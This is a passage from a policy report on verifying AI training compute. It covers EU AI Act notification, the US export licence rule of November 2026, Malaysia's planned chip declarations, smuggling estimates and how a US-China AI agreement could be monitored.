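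Erben and colleagues found that the two methods normally agree to within a factor of two. They suggest treating a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance, but the company in this example needs to understate its total only about threefold, so a regulator that waited for a tenfold gap would miss it. The regulator would do better to start asking questions when the estimates differ by more than a factor of two, although some of the companies it questioned would have made honest mistakes. A developer could also falsify both sets of inputs so that the estimates agree. The regulator would then need a record from somebody else, such as the cloud company's bill.

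Companies can also run identical chips all year and honestly report very different amounts of training compute, because some work does not count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the computing used to generate private training data, even for samples the developer discards, but exclude failed experiments and tests of the finished model.

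Even an accurate computing total is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. They also improve finished models with methods that need very little computing. Erben and colleagues describe one that used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to improve a model originally trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Europe's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable, and gives its developer extra duties on safety and security. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the computing power used in training before the main training run begins. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

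The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent, so a developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵. A developer over the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but must supply the evidence. If a developer never notifies the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model and fine the developer. Developers of smaller general-purpose models do not have to notify the Commission, but most must keep records of the computing power and energy they used, which the Commission can request.

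These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

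The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. Mondaq reports that one set of questions concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models in use, and that another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. It mentions no questions about the size of training runs.

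So far the EU largely relies on what developers tell it. In November 2026 several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about computing power. They reasoned that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The threshold makes this a larger problem, because a developer that successfully understates its compute also avoids the duties that would bring closer scrutiny.

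The AI Act applies to developers anywhere if they put their models on the EU market. An American or Chinese company may therefore have to report a training run to Brussels that it does not have to report at home. This works somewhat like a trade licence, since the company needs access to a market that the EU controls. But a model that a company or an army uses only outside the EU does not have to be reported. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help to check a developer's figures with its cloud company.

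### What the United States and China ask for

The United States had a federal reporting duty for a little over a year. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and the location and computing power of any cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The order also sought to make American cloud companies identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models.

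The company with 10,000 chips would not have had to report under either threshold. Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. According to Erben and colleagues, xAI's Memphis site became the first cluster with 100,000 H100s in July 2024. Its computing power would have been just below the threshold at 16-bit speed, but almost twice the threshold at 8-bit speed. A reporting rule therefore has to specify the number format as well as the limit.

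In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the order that would have required companies to report every quarter on large training runs and clusters, including those they planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final.

China regulates its data centres largely through their energy use. Large new centres need an official energy review before construction, and the biggest energy users must report their consumption to the authorities every year. Rules issued in 2023 require companies to register the algorithms behind some public AI services and to assess the services' security, but set no compute threshold. The industry ministry also publishes national totals for computing power, so officials evidently collect some data on it. Other governments cannot learn from these totals who owns the chips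 or what any single site can do.

### Malaysia's planned law

Malaysia hosts data centres for many foreign companies, some of which may be using the country to get around American limits on selling AI chips to China. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the government was considering a law to monitor the industry. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), companies applying to build a data centre would have to disclose who will run it, where it will be and how many graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip, it will bring in. Operators would also have to report their electricity use. The government expects to present a bill to parliament in 2027.

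Johari later explained that operators would have to declare only the GPUs that American export rules cover. This limits the paperwork but leaves the count incomplete, because an operator could fill a data centre with other chips without having to declare any of them.

The larger gap is in information about customers. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, Johari admits that his ministry does not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, finds this understandable because operators did not previously have to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. But the ministry now needs these details because a US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires data centres to get a licence before providing large amounts of computing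 power to companies headquartered in China.

Counting chips would not fill this gap. Press reports had alleged that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, gave Chinese users access to Nvidia chips. Johari first said that if Speedmatrix bought the chips for its own data centres, he could not see which law would let him investigate. Later that month he said that agencies were looking into the company. Megaspeed says it takes its duties under US export law seriously. If the allegation is true, Speedmatrix could have declared every chip correctly without revealing who was using it.

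### Checking reports with a stock balance

A government can compare the chips that companies declare with the number its country should have:

expected stock = last year's stock + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips retired

Suppose a country starts the year with 100,000 AI chips. It makes 10,000, imports 60,000, exports 15,000 and retires 5,000, so it should end the year with 150,000. If its data centre operators declare only 120,000, officials must account for the other 30,000. Warehouse records might show that 12,000 are waiting for a building or a power connection. The makers' sales records might show that another 8,000 went to universities and small companies that do not have to report. The last 10,000 may have left the country illegally, or somebody may be using them without declaring them.

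Officials can check most of the reported figures against other people's records. TSMC knows how many chips it makes, and the exporting country's customs office records each lawful shipment. Retirements are the hardest figure to check, because often only the owner knows whether it scrapped a chip or sold it. A smuggler can report chips as scrapped, so officials would have to ask for proof of destruction to prevent this.

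Malaysia may soon have much of the data for such a balance. Companies will declare the restricted chips they import, and the country added controls on exporting them in July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Malaysiakini (2026), a Malaysian news site, reports the minister's account of people who rented space in data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. A balance would reveal this if the data centre stopped declaring the chips. If it kept declaring them, the numbers would still add up, and only a physical inspection would show that the chips were gone.

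The method also becomes less useful as a country's stock grows. In the example, the 10,000 missing chips are less than 7 per cent of the expected stock, but they are enough for the training run calculated earlier, which is three times the EU's threshold. In a country with a million chips, they would be 1 per cent, and ordinary mistakes in customs and scrapping records could easily hide them. Serial numbers would help, because officials could then look for particular chips instead of comparing totals.

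A balance for China would have two larger gaps. The AI chips China makes for itself leave no mirror data, and smuggled chips would be missing from its import records. The Chinese government has little reason to help the United States find the smuggled chips.

### Why electricity data cannot count chips

Electricity use can help check reports of computing power because chips need power and the electricity company has its own meter, but that meter measures the whole building. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that some GPUs draw 700 watts and others 1,000, and that officials would also have to know how each server is built and how much power the cooling needs.

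A data centre that draws a steady 20 megawatts has about 15,900 chips if it uses 700-watt chips, such as Nvidia's H100, and the rest of the servers and the cooling add 560 watts per chip. It has about 9,500 if it uses 1,000-watt chips in a less efficient building that adds 1,100 watts per chip. In the second case it has fewer chips but more computing power, because Nvidia's newer 1,000-watt chips are more than twice as fast as the H100. Both estimates are too high if part of the building stores photographs or runs websites.

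The electricity that a data centre reserves is an even worse guide. Malaysia's data centres had contracts for 2,346 megawatts by August 2026 but were using only 1,374, or 58.5 per cent, according to the Singapore newspaper Zaobao (2026). Companies often overestimate their needs when they apply for a connection. The trade minister wants to charge operators for reserved power they do not use, which should bring the two figures closer.

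Electricity data is better at showing that a declaration cannot be true. Sixteen thousand 700-watt chips need more than 11 megawatts at full power, excluding cooling. If a data centre declares that many but draws only 5 megawatts, most of the chips are idle, not yet installed or no longer there. Malaysia wants to detect chips that have been removed. Tom's Hardware notes, however, that companies may import chips well before they use them, so low readings are common among honest operators too. A smuggler who expected the check could also run old servers to make up the missing electricity use. Officials can use the readings to choose which data centres to visit, but someone still has to count the chips on site.

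### No state has to report to another

All of these duties require companies to report to public authorities, but no state has to declare its computing power to another state or to an international body. Governments also do not share the information widely once they have it. The European Commission has to protect the business secrets in the reports it receives, so it cannot freely publish them or pass them to other governments. Malaysia's minister has said that the United States can ask his government where particular chips are, but Malaysia can choose whether to answer.

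When the United States failed to submit its greenhouse gas inventory in 2025, it missed a deadline that other governments could point to. It also revoked its AI reporting order that year, but this broke no promise to other countries. Companies had been reporting only to the US government, so other governments lost no information they were entitled to see.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system, under discussion among computer scientists, in which developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would check that they had done so before giving them access to chips. The board thinks this is technically feasible but does not address the political obstacles. It also warns that developers' own reports do not replace outside checks, and that a developer can rent chips in a country that does not take part.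 The system would be weakest against a large state whose developers and cloud companies all answer to its government, because that government could tell both what to report.

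## Can export licences for AI chips serve as monitoring?

The United States controls exports of AI chips under its own law, without a treaty, and China rejects the controls. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* quotes China's foreign ministry calling the latest rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". China never agreed to the controls, so a Chinese company that obtains a restricted chip may break American law without China breaking any commitment.

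Even so, like the earlier licensing systems for drugs and ozone-depleting gases, the controls produce records about a state that does not report on itself. A future agreement on computing power could use such records.

### The rule of November 2026

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued it as an interim final rule, which means it applies immediately but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Earlier controls mainly covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a third country. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to close that route.

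A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in certain countries. The limit is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), a measure of chip speed. The law firm Katten's summary, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), lists 24 countries and Macau, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule depends on where the ultimate parent company is based, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese. It also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company.

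An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two of its buildings, because the rule counts "linked" data centres together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to work as one, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data.

Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS expects them to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its clients, including who owns those clients directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping anything. A data centre that does not answer therefore does not get its chips, much as a country that sends no estimate of its drug requirements has to accept one set by somebody else.

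The duty to get permission continues after delivery. If a Thai data centre with 5,000 H100s serves only local companies and then starts renting 2,000 of the chips to a Chinese developer, the change requires permission from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This applies even though the chips have not moved, and even if the operator bought them second-hand.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop or risk losing access to American chips. BIS also says an older rule already required a licence in some of these cases, such as when a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data centre's chips. Morrison Foerster thinks such claims about past arrangements can be contested, but BIS is encouraging companies to report their own possible violations,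 which could give it more information.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US government sees a higher risk in these countries that chips will be diverted to users or uses the licence does not allow. Companies with American parents are exempt, but their suppliers must report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month.

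Finally, the rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. At its 16-bit speed, an H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

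12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives the figure as about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which are more than twice as fast.

With the training formula and the 40 per cent use rate from the earlier example, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. They would take about 386 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Training with 8-bit numbers would cut the time to reach the EU's threshold to about 193 days. The chips' TPP would stay the same, because their speed doubles while the bit length halves. A Chinese company could therefore take six months to a year to train a model that the EU presumes to be among the most capable, in a data centre that stays below the American threshold. The cluster that xAI built in Memphis in 2024 was about 130 times larger.

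A developer could try to rent 700 chips from each of fourteen unrelated data centres, giving it 9,800 chips with every centre below the limit. It could hardly use them for one large training run without networking the sites, and the rule might then count them as linked. But separate sites can each run a finished model for their own users, so a company could serve many customers without anybody applying for a licence. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and the method of adding up sites in their public comments.

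### What the licence record shows

The Bureau of Industry and Security normally refuses applications to sell advanced chips to China itself, but since January 2026 it has considered applications for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants to supply a good deal of information.

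| Record | What it can tell the US government | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to sell H200-class chips to China | Quantity, technical specifications, buyer, security measures, and remote users from China and seven other places | Users the buyer did not list, and where the chips are a year later |
| Suppliers' files on foreign data centres | Who the customers are and who owns them | Hidden owners, and anything in a file that BIS never asks to see |
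| Monthly reports on American-owned recipients in the five countries | Sender, recipient, parent companies, product, TPP, quantity and date | Who rents the chips after delivery |

Applications to export H200s to China also give BIS a partial count of American chip stocks. An exporter may send China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers, so it has to state how many it has shipped to them.

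An American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale has to test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States. The test can detect a faster chip sold as an H200, which an inspector reading the paperwork would miss, but it can't show where the chips end up.

None of these records shows what a chip is doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless it requires suppliers to identify their customers. The new rule largely requires this, but the government cannot tell from a customer's name whether the customer is training a large model or running a shopping website. The rule exempts computing power used only to recommend products or posts, provided the supplier files details with BIS. Somebody would have to examine the machines or their software to check that the customer does nothing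 else with them.

The licensing information also belongs to the US government alone. Shepardson and Freifeld reported in July 2026 that BIS had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications. The public learned the totals only in November, when a House committee released them. Under the drug treaties, by contrast, exporting and importing governments both report to an international board, which can compare their figures. An agreement on computing power would need a similar arrangement, or its other parties would have to trust the US government's summary.

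A licensing office can also become lax about checking the answers it receives. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. BIS points to its record of transparency with Congress and to the extra conditions in the January rule. If the unnamed sources are right, exporters would still have submitted the forms, but fewer people would have checked them.

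### How many chips went around the licences?

A licence record contains only the shipments for which somebody applied for a licence, so it omits smuggled chips. In April 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated how much computing power smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. It measured this in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The cases described in indictments and investigative reporting came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Because the authorities and reporters miss many cases, Epoch AI's median estimate is higher, at 660,000, and it is 90 per cent confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

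Epoch AI also says that the 300,000 equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful sources. Smuggled chips would be about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the range and well over half at the high end. If an agreement limited how many chips China could have, this estimate would be too imprecise to show whether China had complied.

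Earlier figures were even less certain. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, gave an estimate of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024. Part of the evidence came from 132 advertisements on Chinese online marketplaces, where sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. The researchers warned that this data was probably unreliable. Smugglers also have an incentive to exaggerate their stock.

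Mirror data, which compares both countries' records of the same trade, provides a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In the ozone example earlier, a smuggler hid the gas from the importing country's customs office. Here the exporter has more reason to conceal the trade, because American law restricts the sale, while the importer could generally declare the servers in China without admitting to any offence there. China's import records may therefore be more accurate than Malaysia's export records, even though the Chinese government opposes the controls.

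The gap of 3.2 billion dollars does not prove smuggling. Customs offices often record imports by the country that made the goods, even if they arrived through another port, and many servers contain no restricted chips. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling on this scale. China could also stop publishing such detailed figures if investigators kept using them to find its suppliers.

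China may soon get more computing power by renting it abroad than by smuggling chips. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If that forecast was right, BIS had been monitoring chip shipments while Chinese companies got most of their foreign computing power over the internet.

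### The Megaspeed allegations

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose Malaysian unit the trade minister promised to examine, involves both routes. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it helped send Nvidia chips to China. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies 'illegal transfer of AI chips' to China* relays a New York Times report, based on commercial trade records, that a sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. The Commerce Department later passed the investigation to the Justice Department, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Singapore is separately investigating possible fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers.

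Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. In December 2025 it said BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia says the allegations were "thoroughly investigated and debunked". In November 2026 Megaspeed promised to cooperate with the American inquiry, according to Associated Press's *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation in US national security* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties* notes that nobody has independently verified the allegations.

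The inspections are evidence in Megaspeed's favour if they took place as the company describes, but the account of their results comes from Megaspeed itself. Nvidia's review is weaker evidence than the governments' would be, because Nvidia sold the chips and its chief executive at the time has since acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. An inspection also shows only that the chips were in place on the day of the visit, unless somebody checks their serial numbers again later.

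More importantly, an inspector who found every chip in its rack would have ruled out smuggling but would not have learned who was using the chips. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) describes Megaspeed as a company whose computing power Chinese firms use remotely. Identifying these users requires examining contracts, payments and user accounts, which is closer to a bank audit than to a customs inspection.

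The purchases also continued for more than a year after the American investigation began. Suppliers did not generally need a licence for such shipments to Malaysia until November 2026, so reporters had to reconstruct the shipments from commercial data. The licence requirement should give BIS this information before the chips leave, and Malaysia's planned law on declaring chips would provide a second set of figures to check it against. Better records would not be enough, because BIS would still have to act on them. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed.

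### China's own gate for the H200

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips, mostly Nvidia's H200 and AMD's roughly equivalent MI325X, to companies with Chinese ties. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million in the same 21 applications. Measured by peak speed, the approved chips have more total computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

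Although the US had approved exports, Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China had begun to decide which chips to admit. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Chinese companies had American permission for up to 100,000 chips each, but Beijing required most of the chips to stay outside the mainland.

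Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, without explaining why. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing a "paucity of orders" as China builds its own chips. But Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Chinese companies seem keener to get the chips than their government is to let them.

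These figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia reported 2.4 billion dollars in sales of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales included all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each chip would have cost 4,000 dollars, a small fraction of the normal price. Nvidia may still own most of the chips or may have sold them in another quarter, or the count may be wrong. BIS and the Chinese authorities each have records that could help explain the discrepancy. Exchanging these records would give H200 shipments the same paired permits as morphine shipments, but neither government has agreed to do so.

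If Beijing keeps the chips out, the American licences also lose much of their value for monitoring. BIS learned from licence applications which Chinese firms wanted chips, how many they wanted, and who would use them remotely. It receives no information from a firm that buys from a Chinese chipmaker instead.

This will probably take some years. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that American controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to mass-produce chips, and that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. But the H200s in Hong Kong suggest that the government may overrule that preference.

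### Certifying countries

Licences could become part of an international system instead of remaining one state's policy. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual AI projects. Its members would agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI, and the organisation would check whether each government had the laws and regulators to apply them.

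Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other specialised hardware to that country. Under the proposal, both measures could be conditions of certification, so a country that kept supplying an outsider could lose its certificate. This would address a weakness of the drug embargo, under which any supplier could gain the business that others gave up.

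The proposal borrows from aviation and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization checks how well governments oversee aviation safety, and countries can restrict flights by airlines from a state with poor oversight. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses countries' laws against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with serious gaps. Banks treat business with a listed country as riskier and more expensive. In both systems, the outside body mainly examines the government, which has to supervise its own companies.

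This would answer part of China's objection to the American controls, because China could help write the standards and the United States would have to meet them too. Monitoring would also take less work, since the organisation could review a few dozen regulators more easily than thousands of data centres. But a certificate would show only that a government is able to enforce the rules, and a capable government may choose not to enforce them against a company it favours. The organisation would still need chip records or inspections to find out whether that had happened.

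Finance also suggests that large states can be harder to penalise. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine pressed for this. Blacklisting Russia would have disrupted payments for many of its partners, while blacklisting a small country has little effect on others.

### When the state makes its own chips

A government that trains models on domestically made chips for domestic use does not depend on other countries in the way that airlines and banks do. Airlines that fly abroad have to land in other countries, and banks need foreign partners to send money abroad.

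Suppose a large state adds a million AI chips a year, 700,000 of them imported. Losing its certificate would cut its supply by 70 per cent. While trade continues, export licences also let its partners count those imports. If five years later the state makes 900,000 chips a year and imports 100,000, a refusal would cut its supply by only a tenth, and licences would cover only that tenth. Its partners lose leverage and information at the same rate, and the threat of refusal gives the state a reason to replace imports sooner.

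The number of chips overstates the state's independence if its own chips are slower than imported ones. If each does half as much work, its 900,000 chips are equivalent to 450,000 imported ones, and the imports still provide about 18 per cent of the new computing power. The state may also depend on foreign machines to make its chips. Certified countries could license those machines, which would extend the record by several years and give some idea of how many chips a factory could produce. But outsiders would still have to estimate how much of that capacity the state used and how many of the chips failed.

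The ban on importing goods made with AI could still hurt a state that makes all its own chips, if its companies sell AI services abroad. It would be hard to apply to ordinary goods, because a customs officer cannot see whether a factory used an uncertified model to design a car part. It would also require other countries to give up far more trade than a ban on chip sales does.

A large state can respond with licensing requirements of its own. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within a day of the November rule's release. The Business Times describes an informal bargain in which the United States held back new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. Countries that denied China chips under a certification scheme could expect the same threat, and those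 without minerals of their own might decide that China's oversight of AI was good enough to certify.

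## How could an AI agreement be monitored if the United States or China held back?

No treaty limits the computing power that the United States or China may use for AI, so neither country has a deadline to comply. In 2026 their presidents met three times and agreed on a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and a spoken understanding about military decisions. Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements, which can be used to work out what other countries could still learn if one of the two signed and then delayed.

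### What the two governments have agreed

In May the presidents decided that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They set up the talks in Washington in September, along with a direct channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

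Neither passage requires a government to declare chips, report training runs or admit inspectors. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each state would be reporting on itself, and until the two governments define a serious incident and set a deadline for reporting it, neither can accuse the other of reporting late.

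Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xi's public wording was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports him saying that the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control.

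According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or decided which operations count as major. Even with a definition, a promise to keep humans in charge would be much harder to check than a limit on chips, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show whether an officer or a program approved a strike.

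The incident channel could still be useful if it stays modest. Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks when they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both see some value in talking. There is some support for this from 2023, when Russia suspended New START but kept giving notice of missile launches under a narrow 1988 agreement.

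Both presidents say they want some rules. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump saying after Shenzhen that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. In September he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that as the leader in AI it had no reason to share its work with China. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His refusal to open it up may matter more than his views on regulation, because inspectors cannot verify anything in a data centre that is closed to them.

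China's government objects mainly to limits that other countries impose on it. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development and continued restrictions on chip sales to China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Xi has called for a global governance framework, but none of these remarks commits China to letting foreigners count its chips.

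### Watching, tracking and finding chips

An agreement limiting AI training would have to cover every group of chips large enough to break the limit. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide this work into three tasks: watching known chips, tracking new ones, and finding undeclared ones.

The parties would gather known chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors, aided by cameras and instruments, would check whether the owners were using them for permitted work. If the monitors could not tell whether the work was permitted, the operator would have to switch the chips off. In the worst case, someone could cut the power to the whole building.

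Monitors would follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored facility. This is feasible because few companies can make the parts and equipment. TSMC dominates both manufacturing and packaging, three companies make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. If a factory refused monitoring, the other parties could try to halt its production or cut off its supply of equipment.

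States would declare most of their existing chips when they join, and monitors would then search for any left out. If monitors also tracked every new chip, they would have to search only once, because nobody could add to a hidden stock later. If a state postpones its declaration, the others would have to find its entire existing stock using methods meant for finding the few chips missing from a declaration.

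Koopmanschap and Barten think that watching and tracking chips is technically feasible today, and that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail. This task has also had less attention. In eight proposals for AI agreements, they identified fifteen kinds of measures for watching known chips, eleven for controlling the supply of new ones and eight for finding hidden ones. Two of the proposals had no measures for finding hidden chips.

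### How much can outsiders find?

About 20.2 million advanced AI chips exist worldwide, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not. Epoch AI has located facilities that hold only 15 per cent of the world total, or about 3 million chips. A determined search could find more, because Epoch AI looked only for very large data centres and relied on public sources such as building permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. The largest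 hidden cluster could therefore contain roughly a million chips at most.

Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling equipment that would normally serve a much bigger building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A small building with a row of large cooling towers therefore warrants closer inspection.

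The method may not work for data centres below about 10 megawatts. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 needs no unusual cooling. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one, but the sample had only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

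Electricity records have a similar limit. Steady power use day and night distinguishes a data centre from most offices and shops, but not from many factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US energy statistics agency has identified 137 mining sites in the United States. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres use more than 10 megawatts, and an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Investigators could check each data centre above 10 megawatts, but could hardly check every one above 0.1 megawatts.

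All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

### A draft agreement with very low limits

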